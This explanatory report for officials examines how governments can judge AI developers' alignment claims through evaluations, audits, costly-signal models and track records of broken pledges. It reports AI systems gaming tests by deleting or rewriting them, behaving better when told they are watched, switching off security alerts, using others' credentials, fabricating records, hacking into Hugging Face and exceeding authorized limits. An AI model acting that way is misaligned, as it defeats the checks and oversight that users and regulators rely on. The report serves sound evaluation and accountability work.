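# Showing governments that an AI developer's alignment work is real: signals, audits and evaluation standards

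## What officials need to know about alignment work

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. Alignment work is the research, training, testing and monitoring a company does to try to make its models aligned, or to find out whether they are. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all say they do this work. When officials buy a model, pay for research or investigate an accident, they have to decide how far to believe these companies.

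Many companies now give software tasks to coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run programs with little supervision. Programmers check the result with tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. If a test fails because the code has a bug, the agent can fix the bug, delete the test, or change the answer the test expects, and all three remove the failure from the test results. An agent that deletes or changes the test may be a very able programmer, but on this occasion it is not aligned. This happens in ordinary use. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer who complained that an assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

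Zhong and colleagues also counted such cases by altering tests in existing programming exercises to contradict the written instructions. For example, a function that should return 2 for a given input now had to return 3. A model can pass these tests only by cheating. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the tasks in a set drawn from real software projects and on 2.9% in a set of short puzzles. On a third set, stricter wording of the instructions reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. A cheating rate therefore means little unless the developer also names the test set and the instructions.

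Newer models cheat too, at very different rates. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave impossible puzzles to three of Anthropic's current models and found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. When he told Sonnet that an AI reviewer would read the whole session afterwards, its cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 8. A single-author preprint is weak evidence for the exact figures, but the drop illustrates why the definition of alignment includes the words "also when nobody is watching".

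### Claims about effort, practice and results

A developer that says it takes alignment seriously may be making any of three kinds of claim. An effort claim is about money, computing power and staff, for example "a tenth of our researchers work on alignment". A practice claim is that the company follows its own procedures, for example "we test every model for sabotage before our staff may use it". A results claim is about how the models behave, for example "our coding agent does not tamper with tests".

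To check a claim about how much effort a company puts into alignment, an outsider needs its budgets, payrolls and computing logs, and must judge which projects count as alignment work. Checking a claim about practice takes dated test records, minutes of release decisions, and conversations with staff who would know about exceptions. Evidence of results comes only from the models' behaviour, in tests and in use, and to some extent from their internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for computing power, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Claims about effort and practice mostly call for verification, and claims about results for evaluation.

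None of these claims implies another. A company can spend heavily on research that fails, or follow a weak procedure exactly. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 shows how easily the claims can be confused. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Meeting both deadlines would be evidence about the companies' practice, but not about results, such as whether the models stay out of computer systems they aren't authorized to enter, which the controls should monitor.

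Claims about effort are open to safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety work when it mainly improves a model's capability (what it is able to do) or the company's reputation. For example, a developer might train its agent on many more programming problems and announce the fall in bugs as progress on safety. The agent is now a better programmer, but it may respond to a test it cannot pass just as it did before. The whole cost of the training would still appear in the accounts as safety spending. Calling such work safety research is not always deceptive, because some research improves both safety and capability, and researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

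### The information gap

The developer holds the models, the training records and the knowledge of its staff, and it benefits from being believed. Outsiders mostly have what it chooses to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that published material rarely includes the precise conditions of a test, whether the result holds beyond them, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They also describe companies pressing safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product can ship on time. Several of these authors work for bodies that carry out or promote outside assessments, so they have an interest in recommending them, but reporters describe similar problems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that the reports companies publish with new models often give little detail about how they reached their results. Business Standard's *As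 AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

Publication does not show that alignment research has been independently checked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked in ten alignment papers for evidence that someone independent had checked the central claim by repeating the work, auditing it or attacking it, and found none. The sample is small and was coded by one person. Within his margin of error, the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as about 28%.

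Some of the secrecy is justified. Details of how a model could help someone build a weapon, or of how its safeguards work, would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers should keep many such details confidential, so publishing everything is not the solution. The gap also costs careful developers money, because a careless company can make the same claims at lower expense if buyers and officials cannot tell the two apart.

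The people on the outside of the gap differ in what they can do about it:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models, often before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel access and relies on the developers' goodwill.
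- Its US counterpart, a Commerce Department unit that was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year, no permanent leader and, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), has stopped publishing its research.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
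- State regulators and attorneys general in the United States enforce state laws on AI and can pursue companies that deceive the public.
- Public and charitable funders choose which alignment research to pay for, and need to know whether a project is what its title promises.

Where the law gives officials no right of access, the developer sets the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over those who test their models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers developers expertise and says it does not aim to mandate requirements.

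### Who assesses, and what they may see

In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own model or conduct. A second-party assessment comes from a customer, such as a ministry that tests a model before signing a contract. A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither builds nor buys the model, such as the AI Security Institute or a nonprofit testing group. The developer knows the most but has the strongest motive to report good news. A customer wants to find faults, but usually only those that affect its own use. A third party has less at stake in the result, but it may depend on the developer for access and sometimes for income. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is a third-party assessment that draws on non-public information. In 2026, some companies began admitting evaluators to their offices in an attempt to deepen that access.

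The conclusions these assessors can reach depend on what the developer lets them see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. To check claims about effort and practice, assessors also need access to the company's documents and staff.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What stays out of sight |
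|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model queries and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Any behaviour that the queries did not trigger |
| Grey-box | Also read some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Most of the model's internals |
| White-box | Inspect the internals in full and, in the wider sense of the term, the training data and records | Decisions that left no written trace |
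| Company records and interviews | Read budgets, minutes and internal reports, and question staff | How the model behaves |

The rows provide different kinds of evidence, and one cannot always replace another. Assessors cannot learn from any number of queries whether a company overrode its own release procedure, or from a full set of minutes whether the agent deletes tests. Black-box access is also limited as a way to study the model's behaviour. Sampling covers very few of the possible inputs, and the result depends on how skilfully the assessor asks. If the developer offers only the public version of a model, its guardrails may hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few trials for a firm conclusion.

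Lack of time limits an assessor as much as lack of access does. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release but got four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

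### Why good behaviour is harder to show than ability

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulation of a fictional research company's computer network. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and the institute said that the test was solved the first time it was used. One success is enough to show that the model has this ability, and the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". But the simulated network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the model would beat a well-guarded company.

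No number of clean test results can prove that an AI system always behaves well. Suppose an assessor gives a coding agent 1,000 tasks and it never tampers with a test. If the agent's true rate of tampering is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)^1000, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 0.3%. In general, *n* clean results support a claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. An agent that performs a million tasks a day could pass this assessment and still tamper 3,000 times a day. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the assessor would need about three million clean results.

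Even that arithmetic makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes that the tests resemble the tasks the agent will meet in use. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose model, because the range of situations it could face has no limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concluded that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It also treated what a model can do and how likely it is to do it as separate questions for measurement. OpenAI acknowledges the limits of testing in *How we measure alignment*, writing that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and therefore relies on proxies.

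The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. A model may behave better as a result, as Sonnet did when Ghosh announced a reviewer. In one OpenAI study, however, models that reasoned a great deal about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An assessor may therefore not know in advance whether a test will overstate or understate how well a model behaves. Models with better test scores in the same study still tended to behave better in real use, which makes tests more useful for comparing two models than for certifying one.

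A perfect score can also hide the conduct in question. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, and let them see only some of the tests. The hidden tests combined features that the visible ones checked one at a time, so a program that met the specification would pass both. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones and were wider for smaller models.

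Proving that something is absent is hard in general, so a developer that says its model *cannot* help with a cyberattack faces the same difficulty. It is easy to show that a model does have a bad behaviour or a dangerous capability. One deleted test refutes the claim that an agent never deletes tests, so outsiders can usually place more weight on a developer's bad news than on its good news. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents switched off security alerts because it took an instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications. OpenAI also gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to provoke misbehaviour, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. If they had found nothing, that would have shown only that this particular search, with this much computing power, did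 not find misbehaviour.

A test that finds no problem is still useful evidence, and how useful depends on how hard the testers searched. Navaie proposes treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe attempts to disprove it, and compares this to medicine, where trials cannot cover every patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable. Researchers differ on how much such attempts have established. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that results reveal little about behavior outside the settings tested, but that there is strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe they are unwatched.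 If he is right, the kind of evidence Mallen relies on will be harder to collect for the next models.

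## Commitments and costly actions: when they are believable

Officials who cannot see inside a company often have to judge it by its promises and by what it gives up to keep them. A careless company can copy a careful one's wording for free, but it cannot so easily copy an action that would lose it more than it could hope to gain. Economists call such an action a costly signal and have modeled when one should convince an outsider.

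### Costly signals and cheap talk

Michael Spence published the basic model in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the model, employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. Reaching a required level of education, *R*, costs the less productive workers *R* and the more productive workers, who find studying easier, *R*/2. Education does not make either group more productive.

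Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches the required level, *R*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would spend *R* to raise his pay by 1, so he does not try if *R* is above 1. A more productive worker would spend only *R*/2, so he meets the requirement if *R* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and employers who rely on it judge workers correctly.

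The requirement works only because studying is harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for everyone, either both groups would do it or neither would. Large budgets for alignment research have this weakness. A company that spends a billion dollars on such research has shown that it is rich, but a rival indifferent to alignment might spend as much for the same favourable headlines.

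*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) studies the opposite case, cheap talk, in which the speaker can send any message without direct penalty and the listener cannot check it. The paper shows that the listener learns less as the two sides' interests diverge. In its best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the speaker wants the listener to believe a number that is too high by a fixed amount.

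Suppose a model's safety is rated from 0 to 1, and the developer would like officials to rate it 0.1 too high. Officials cannot take an exact figure at face value, because every developer would inflate its own. At best, the developer can credibly tell them whether the model is above or below 0.3. If the developer wants a rating that is 0.25 or more too high, officials learn nothing from what it says. They also learn nothing from a company that wants the best possible rating regardless of the truth.

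Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied this thinking to AI companies and concluded that statements of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them also tend to behave ethically. Rosenstock also noted that companies can send cheap signals without changing their behaviour, but that sincere firms may be unable to send expensive ones and stay in business against less scrupulous competitors.

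### When silence is bad news

A company can prove some of its claims. It cannot lie about these, but it can keep quiet. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under certain conditions keeping quiet does not help.

Suppose five developers have models that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test. If none publishes its score, officials assume the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing, so they do. Officials now assume that the other three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and everyone can work out its score.

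The argument fails if publishing does enough harm to the developer. Suppose publishing reveals secrets and leaves each developer 15 points worse off. The developer with 60 still publishes, since ending up with 45 is better than being taken for a 40. The developer with 40 now stays quiet, because it would have 25 if it published and 30 if it stayed quiet. Officials can no longer tell this mediocre developer from a bad one. Publishing alignment tests can do this kind of harm, since a full report may show attackers how a safeguard works.

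It also fails if officials do not know whether the developer has a result to hide. A developer that dislikes its result can withhold it and pretend it never ran the test, and one that expects a bad score may decide not to run it. Requiring every developer to run the same test would remove that excuse.

Someone must also be able to verify what the company publishes, or a bad company can invent a good score. And the audience must notice what is missing and think less of the company for it. A specialist at an evaluation body may notice that a developer left out a test it reported for its previous model, but a procurement officer reading one system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks) probably won't.

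### A worked example: agreeing to an audit

A company that invites an auditor is taking a risk, and the size of the risk depends on what it has to hide. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a company, being caught in a false claim costs it 20, and the audit itself costs 1. A company that declines the audit gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the auditor flags the company, accepting is worth on average

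10 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q* − 1 = 9 − 30*q*.

Suppose auditors wrongly flag a sincere company 5% of the time. The company gains 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 on average, so it accepts. An insincere company that auditors would catch with probability *q* gains 9 − 30*q* on average, so it accepts if *q* is below 30% and declines if *q* is above 30%.

A small change in the detection rate around that point makes a large difference to officials. The last column of the table assumes that half of all companies are sincere.

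| Chance of catching an insincere company | Its average gain from accepting | Its choice | Chance that a company with a clean audit is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | Accepts | 51% |
| 20% | 3 | Accepts | 54% |
| 29% | 0.3 | Accepts | 57% |
| 31% | −0.3 | Declines | 100% |
| 60% | −9 | Declines | 100% |

If an audit is weak, every company accepts it, and a clean report barely raises officials' confidence that a company is sincere above the 50% they started with. If it is strong enough, only sincere companies volunteer, so officials learn most of what they need from a company's decision to accept. Officials need to know the audit's detection rate to tell whether it is strong enough to deter insincere companies, and researchers have begun to measure such rates in experiments.

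The 30% threshold depends on the stakes. It equals the value of being believed minus the cost of the audit, divided by the value of being believed plus the penalty for being caught. If the penalty is only 5, the auditor has to catch 60% of insincere companies to deter them. If a large government contract raises the value of being believed to 100 and the penalty stays at 20, the threshold rises to 82.5%. An audit strict enough for a research grant may therefore be too weak for a defence contract, unless the penalty grows with the contract. Sincere companies would also stop volunteering if auditors wrongly flagged them 30% of the time.

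Staff, as well as auditors, can make it more likely that a false claim is exposed. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage proposes paying people who report false claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud. One of his examples is a laboratory that deceives outside auditors by choosing which model to show them. The auditors might never find out, but some of the staff would know. Brundage warns that these rewards need careful design because they could also encourage people to leak trade secrets or invent misconduct.

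The example is simplified in two ways. The 10 for being believed is fixed, although officials who realise that everyone accepts a weak audit would stop rewarding those who do. The example also assumes that companies know whether their claims are true. A developer may mistakenly believe that its coding agent never tampers with tests. It will then welcome the auditor, and its willingness is evidence of good faith but not of an aligned model.

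### Four kinds of costly signal

Political scientists use the same idea to explain how governments convince rivals that they mean what they say. According to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, political scientists traditionally recognised two ways to do this: paying a cost up front that the sender cannot recover, and making a public threat or promise that would be costly to break. The paper extends the list to four. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied four mechanisms from the scholarly literature to AI. The examples in the table are from its report, and the last column adds a way each could mislead.

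| Signal | When the sender pays | AI example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Nobody can prove the breach, or the wording is too vague to break |
| Sunk costs | At the start, with no way to recover the money | Large investments in testing facilities | The facilities also help to build better products |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for how data centres use their chips | The company stops paying when attention moves on |
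| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | The investment pays for itself, so an insincere company would make it too |

CSET defines costly signals more loosely than Spence's model does, counting any statement or action if the sender would lose something by backing down. Under Spence's model, officials must also know that the loss would deter an insincere company, which is much harder to establish. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that companies may view these losses differently than governments do, that some signals are unintentional, and that transparency can conflict with privacy and security.

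The companies' best-known commitments are attempts to bind their own future actions, so their record shows how serious the consequences have been when they broke or changed a promise.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for what it called superalignment, or aligning AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Computing power is scarce inside an AI company, and chips running alignment experiments can't be used to build products. The promise would have been expensive to keep, and it looked like a precise claim about effort.

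Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller allocation in the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* in April 2026 put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

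These accounts rely heavily on people who had left or were unhappy, and no outsider has published the computing logs. But they agree on the main point, and OpenAI could have published figures to refute them.

Nobody could have proved a breach from the wording alone. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the last. On the last reading, even the *New Yorker*'s figure would have been on schedule. The announcement also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have counted related work elsewhere in the company. And because the 20% applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, its share of the total would have shrunk as the company added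 capacity. If capacity had doubled every year, the promised amount would have equalled 2.5% of it after three years.

The chance of exposure was also low. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign or broke the agreement. His sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. But even an unenforced threat can keep people quiet, which works like a lower detection rate in the audit example.

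OpenAI's defence was that it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm, as Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. That could be a sensible way to run alignment work, but it makes the promise harder to check, because outsiders cannot tell where alignment work ends and ordinary research begins. A checkable promise would have specified the chip-hours for each year, defined which projects counted, and let an outsider read the usage logs.

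### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this version defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if its measures fell behind. A pause would have been far more expensive than a research budget, so this was a stronger attempt to tie the company's hands than OpenAI's.

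Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would no longer commit to pausing training or delaying the release of new models, even when they outpaced its safety measures. It cited fiercer competition and the lack of effective industry-wide regulation. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

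A company's pledge to pause on its own is hardest to keep when the pause is supposed to apply. The company will honour the pledge as long as breaking it would do the company more harm than pausing. In 2023, no model was close to triggering the pause Anthropic had pledged, so the pledge was easy to keep. By 2026, rivals would have carried on during a pause, and no law would have stopped them.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a company insider, points out that Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, and had specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not adhering to similar ones. The post concedes that it was still easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Officials who relied on the pledge without reading the exceptions thought Anthropic had promised more than it had.

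thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely instead on arguments it finds reasonable itself. The blogger added that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. But he also listed what the old policy had achieved. Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had developed their own frameworks, and lawmakers had written the idea of such a framework into California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A commitment can still be useful even if the company later breaks it, provided that rivals and legislatures have already copied it.

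Anthropic announced on its website that it had abandoned its promise, dated the change, and keeps the earlier versions of its policy public. It issued three further revisions between 2 April and 26 May 2026, each with a marked-up comparison. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's shortfall, by contrast, from anonymous sources. The difference matters to officials because abandoning a promise openly is better evidence of honesty than doing so secretly, although it protects the public no better.

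Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company mainly to disclosure, through a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. In CSET's terms, Anthropic has moved from tying its hands towards paying in instalments. Officials can check whether a report appeared on time far more easily than whether a company would have paused in circumstances that never arose. But a company can publish an accurate report on a dangerous model and release the model anyway.

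The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023 and 2024 sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examines how far the companies' own publications showed compliance. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, scored each company on all of them for a total of 480 judgements, and counted only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

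The average score was a little over 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3%. Every company reported its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since customers want to know what a product can do. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. Only Google and Inflection got credit for giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

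Some high scores mean little. Fourteen companies scored 100% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many build no models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6%. Because the average score was near 50%, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as "empowering trust and safety teams".

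A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so silence lowers a company's score. Wang and colleagues concede that companies may have kept commitments without publishing proof, since most of the commitments did not require it. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about weight security, because disclosure could help thieves. Officials then cannot tell a careful company from a negligent one. But for each security indicator, at least one company published enough to meet it, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

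Relying on companies' own publications can also make scores too high. Wang and colleagues left out press reports and leaks, and OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research seven months after Kahn's story about the missing computing power. OpenAI may well have deserved the point, since it had published safety research. But the scores measure what companies can document, which tends to favor large companies with staff to write reports. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, while the other signatories averaged 40.7%.

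The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have kept a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence of success and require a public report, for example after six months, explaining what the company did differently. People interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* nonetheless called voluntary commitments a good first step that was faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of later rules.

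The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, assesses companies more broadly. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators and six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Five companies also answered its questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best from A+ to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

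Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, the weakest domain, which covers plans and research for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers judged that the leaders' public statements about safety were a poor guide to their conduct.

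The grades involve a good deal of judgement. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided what mattered most, and it kept individual marks confidential. It says that it cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are true, and that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company with excellent tests could still lose marks for not answering the institute's own questionnaire, or for not endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

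The index is more useful for following one company over time than for deciding whether a particular model is aligned. Because its indicators stay largely the same between editions, the institute could document the retreat from the pause pledges. xAI, which for the first time since the index began did not return the questionnaire, fell from fourth place to seventh. This may have contributed, but the reviewers also found large gaps in its testing and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

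### Pauses and withheld releases

Statements in favour of a pause have become common. The Future of Life Institute records that, within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None offered to go first, or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

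An endorsement on these terms commits a company to almost nothing, because the conditions may never be met. It can still be sincere, since a company that would lose its market by stopping alone has good reason to ask for everyone to stop together. Officials can learn more from what a company does to bring the conditions about, for example whether it helps to develop ways of verifying a pause, or keeps promises such as the one Altman made in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI.

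Actually holding back a model is more expensive. CSET's 2023 report credited Anthropic for delaying its Claude model until another company had released something similar, which showed that it was willing to avoid a rush to market. The report classed the delay as an instalment cost. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

The companies held back more in 2026. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause. Reuters relayed in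 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

The shelved release is better evidence than any of the pauses because it had an identifiable cost. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished or nearly finished product while its competitors kept selling theirs. But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because an agent that exceeds its authority can damage a customer's systems and the customer may sue. Withholding a defective product is ordinary commercial prudence, like delaying a car with faulty brakes.

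Even on that reading, officials learn that OpenAI's tests could produce unfavorable results and that its managers acted on such results at least once, even though doing so hurt a launch. They do not learn whether OpenAI would do the same if the danger were to the public rather than to its customers.

Other explanations reduce the credit further. The pauses followed break-ins that outsiders already knew about, so carrying on as before would have been embarrassing and perhaps legally risky. Reports that a model is too risky to sell also advertise how powerful it is. And shelving a model may cost less than it appears to, because a company can move its chips and engineers to the next one. The AI Security Institute had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 1 December. If OpenAI carried most of the work on version 6.1 over to it, the company lost a few months of sales rather than the whole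 investment, which would make the shelving a reducible cost.

Officials should also check who decided to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. The department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). To customers, the suspension would have looked the same as a voluntary withdrawal, but obeying an order reveals little about what a company would do without one.

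Outsiders can observe a missing product more easily than a pause in training. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. Outsiders also could not see which training runs had stopped. A developer could make its next pause more convincing by announcing in advance which test result would trigger it and letting an outside body read the computing logs while it lasts. Both steps would also make the pause harder to fake, because a company that kept training would have to falsify those logs.

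## Published research: separating alignment work from capability work

Outsiders can check a research paper more thoroughly than a promise, because a paper describes a method and gives results that others can try to reproduce. A good paper shows that a developer employs people who understand a problem, and that a fix worked on a particular model under particular conditions. But developers choose the label "alignment research" themselves, so they can still present capability work as safety work ("safetywashing").

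### The 2024 safetywashing study

Researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks do not.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medicine, common-sense reasoning and other subjects. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a single capability score. Llama-3 70B, one of the larger models, scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

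They then ran the models on each safety benchmark and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the models' order on it matched their order on the capability score. The correlation is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*³ − *n*), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 on a safety benchmark, the correlation is 90%. If their safety ranks are instead 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3, it is −30%.

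The table gives some of the results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI systems that outperform people | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
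| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
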